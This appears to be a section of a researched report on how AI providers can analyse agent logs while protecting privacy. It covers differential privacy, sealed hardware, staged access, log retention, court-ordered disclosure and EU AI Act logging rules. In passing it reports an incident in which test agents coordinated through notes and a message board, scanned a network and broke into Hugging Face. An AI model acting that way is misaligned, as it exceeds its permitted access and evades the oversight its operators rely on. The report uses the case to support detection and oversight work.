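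Counting operators instead of sessions is more useful. Each operator can change the number of operators who sent over 500 e-mails by at most one, so noise of scale 2 is enough to protect whole operators. A provider could publish that about 30 operators exceeded that threshold without revealing which ones. The provider would still have to link sessions to operators before adding the noise, so the join keys would exist inside the company.

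### Google's pipelines

Urania, which Google researchers developed, applies differential privacy to a system much like Clio. It adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A language model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the most frequent keywords, so it cannot repeat a detail from a conversation.

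This protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The share fell from 72.3% at the weakest privacy setting to 7.8% at the strongest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The separate ε values add up to about 17 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strongest. Since e^5 is about 148, even the strongest setting gives a fairly weak guarantee.

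Much stronger protection is possible with more data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study how people create and edit images with Google's Gemini. They sorted 2.1 million conversations into about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04. With about 2,500 conversations per cluster, the noise added for privacy matters little. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, so a small fleet with unusual requests would not have appeared in the results.

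Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a person has written. If a method protects each conversation with a given ε, the guarantee for a person with k conversations weakens to kε. Somebody with 200 conversations in the image study would have an ε of 8, which allows their data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 3,000. Razeghi points out that a fixed guarantee for users would require limiting what each user contributes to every affected step.

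Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania with very weak privacy settings. With Claude models, 65% of the diseases the cautious attack named were correct at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25, compared with 100% for Clio. A formal guarantee evidently helps, although few companies would use settings this weak.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google system, can show how different properties of a conversation are related. It starts from the questions an analyst wants to answer and sorts each conversation into categories for several properties, such as a patient's symptoms and the tests a doctor suggests. It then publishes an artificial table whose rows match no real conversation. The table roughly preserves how often the categories occur together, so it can supply some of the joint frequencies that separate totals leave out.

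Chen and colleagues tested both systems with questions about WildChat. At ε = 1, an AI analyst that had only SHIP's table answered 63% of them correctly, compared with 6% for one that had only Urania's output. The test favours SHIP, which was built for such questions, while Urania is for open-ended exploration. SHIP did no better with weaker privacy (59% at ε = 10), so noise was probably not the main cause of its errors.

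SHIP did badly when the order of events mattered. Chen and colleagues asked for the sequence of topics in each of 10,000 artificial conversations. The table contained too many short sequences and failed to recover long ones, because each long sequence was too rare to meet the privacy threshold. An analyst needs such long sequences to follow how work passes from one agent to another. The artificial rows also have no real account numbers or times that could link them to other logs.

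### Sealed hardware

Differential privacy limits what published results reveal, but somebody still has to process the raw conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that does this inside *trusted execution environments*, sealed-off parts of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. A language model analyses the conversations there, and the system releases only totals with added noise. Outsiders can check the system's privacy guarantees without the provider's cooperation.

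Users then have to trust the hardware and the approved program instead of the provider's staff. The published totals have the same limits as any other differentially private totals, so the hardware alone doesn't make a small fleet visible.

Such hardware could in principle do more if people agreed on a different program. For example, OpenAI and Hugging Face could each have submitted the credentials and addresses from their investigations, and the program could have released only the values that appeared on both lists. Any match would have shown that the two cases were related without either company seeing the rest of the other's data. But a program that releases exact matches gives up the protection of noise, so somebody has to decide which matches justify that.

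### Identities only after an alert

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, but this applies to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and staff can trace results to accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees can see these results. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read the conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged.

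This is a form of *staged access*. Analysts first look at patterns, and the sessions and identities behind them can be seen only after an alert. In one case, Clio found many accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but reviewers concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and removed them. The research version might have shown the topic of the spam, but not that the accounts belonged together. Tamkin and colleagues also report finding accounts that resold access to Claude.

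The drawback is that the provider must keep the join keys, and users depend on its internal rules. False alarms also reduce privacy, in addition to wasting time. If staff could open an operator's sessions after every alert from the detector in the earlier example, they would read the records of about 10,000 innocent customers to find nine guilty ones. Requiring several independent checks before anyone gets access would prevent most of these unnecessary searches.

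The following table compares the methods.

| Method | Totals over all sessions | Totals per operator | Relations between sessions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio in research use | Yes, for common activities | No | Only that sessions are similar | No |
| Differential privacy for each session (Urania, SHIP) | Yes, with little noise in large groups | No | No | Only from an experiment |
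| Differential privacy for each operator | Yes, if the total is large | Only how many operators exceed a limit | Only how many operators have linked sessions | Rarely |
| Secure hardware with noisy totals | As for the noise it uses | As for the noise it uses | As for the noise it uses | As for the noise it uses |
| Staged access | Yes | Yes, after an alert | Yes, after an alert, if the logs contain them | Sometimes, from full transcripts |

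An experiment is an exception because it needs only totals. In the shop's test of its shared folder, 30 sessions with the folder and 4 without it sent the unusual apology. If the shop added noise of scale 2 to each count, the published difference would usually be between 18 and 34, which would still be clear evidence that the folder had an effect.

### How far back the records go

An analyst can join only records that still exist. Suppose a campaign uses one session a week, and a detector needs ten sessions to recognise it. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days will never have more than five of these sessions at once. A provider that keeps them for 180 days will have about 25.

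Retention periods vary by customer and contract. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced a five-year period for consumers who allow it to train models on their data, according to a summary by Plushcap (2025), a site that tracks company blogs. Those who declined stayed on the 30-day period. The change did not apply to business customers or companies that build on its models through the API.

Some organisations have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their conversations after processing them. Clio excludes these accounts even from safety investigations. At most, a provider can check such requests as they arrive. It can't go back to them if it later learns what to look for, so any investigation would depend on the customer's own logs.

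### When a court wants the logs

A court may order a company to keep logs it planned to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and users' conversations were evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced the newspaper's articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that OpenAI called the order an overreach that put its users' privacy at risk. The court refused within days to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

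OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires the company to keep the logs it had already preserved, including conversations that users expected to disappear that summer.

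The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. The publishers had asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to share 20 million after removing identifying details, and she upheld the order in December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she saw no proven risk to users, given this removal and a court order protecting the data. Only lawyers could see the logs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million. These logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop its models from reproducing protected texts.

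The 20 million logs were at most about 0.2% of the "tens of billions" that OpenAI kept. A sample like this can show how often ChatGPT repeats newspaper articles, but it would be almost useless for finding coordination because it would include both sides of only about four in a million exchanges between two sessions. Court-ordered disclosure can therefore affect many people's privacy without giving anyone a useful view of a fleet.

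### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers of these systems and deployers, the organisations that use them, must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the Act's obligations were due to start. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety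 component in regulated products.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act does not apply where other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that wants to keep identifiable logs for longer needs a reason that justifies the period, and the chance that they might be useful one day would probably not be enough.

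The Act will help people investigate fleets of agents only in some cases. The shop's e-mail agent is probably not a high-risk system, so these articles would not set a minimum time for keeping its logs. The articles also don't require different operators to use a common identifier, so two companies could both comply and still have logs that nobody can join.

### Longer or shorter?

The July incident is a good argument for keeping logs for a long time. The note of 12 May, in which an agent asked others for a file, was 69 days old when OpenAI realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the company had deleted transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the record of how the incident began. Investigators can also use old logs to clear people, for example by showing that an account behaved in the same unusual way long before a campaign started.

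Long retention is easier to justify for a company's own tests than for its customers' conversations. OpenAI's test transcripts presumably contained little about private individuals. A customer who has one conversation a day leaves 30 records in a month and more than 1,800 in five years, all linked by the account number. Anyone who breaks into the log storage gets the whole history, along with any passwords agents have copied into their transcripts. As the New York case showed, a court can also require a company to use stored conversations for a purpose its customers never expected.

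A company can avoid some of this conflict by keeping some data longer than others. For instance, it could delete conversation text after a month and keep times and scrambled account identifiers for a year. An analyst could then still count sessions and see which accounts were active at the same time, but could no longer read what the agents wrote. The remaining data would still be a profile, since times alone reveal when somebody works and sleeps.

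An alert could then stop the deletion of records that may be connected to it, including those of other accounts. This works only if somebody recognises the alert's importance early enough. If OpenAI had deleted text after 30 days, the note of 12 May would have been gone by 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged the network scan. Stopping deletion around 26 May, when an internal team first noticed an agent using the message board, would have saved it.
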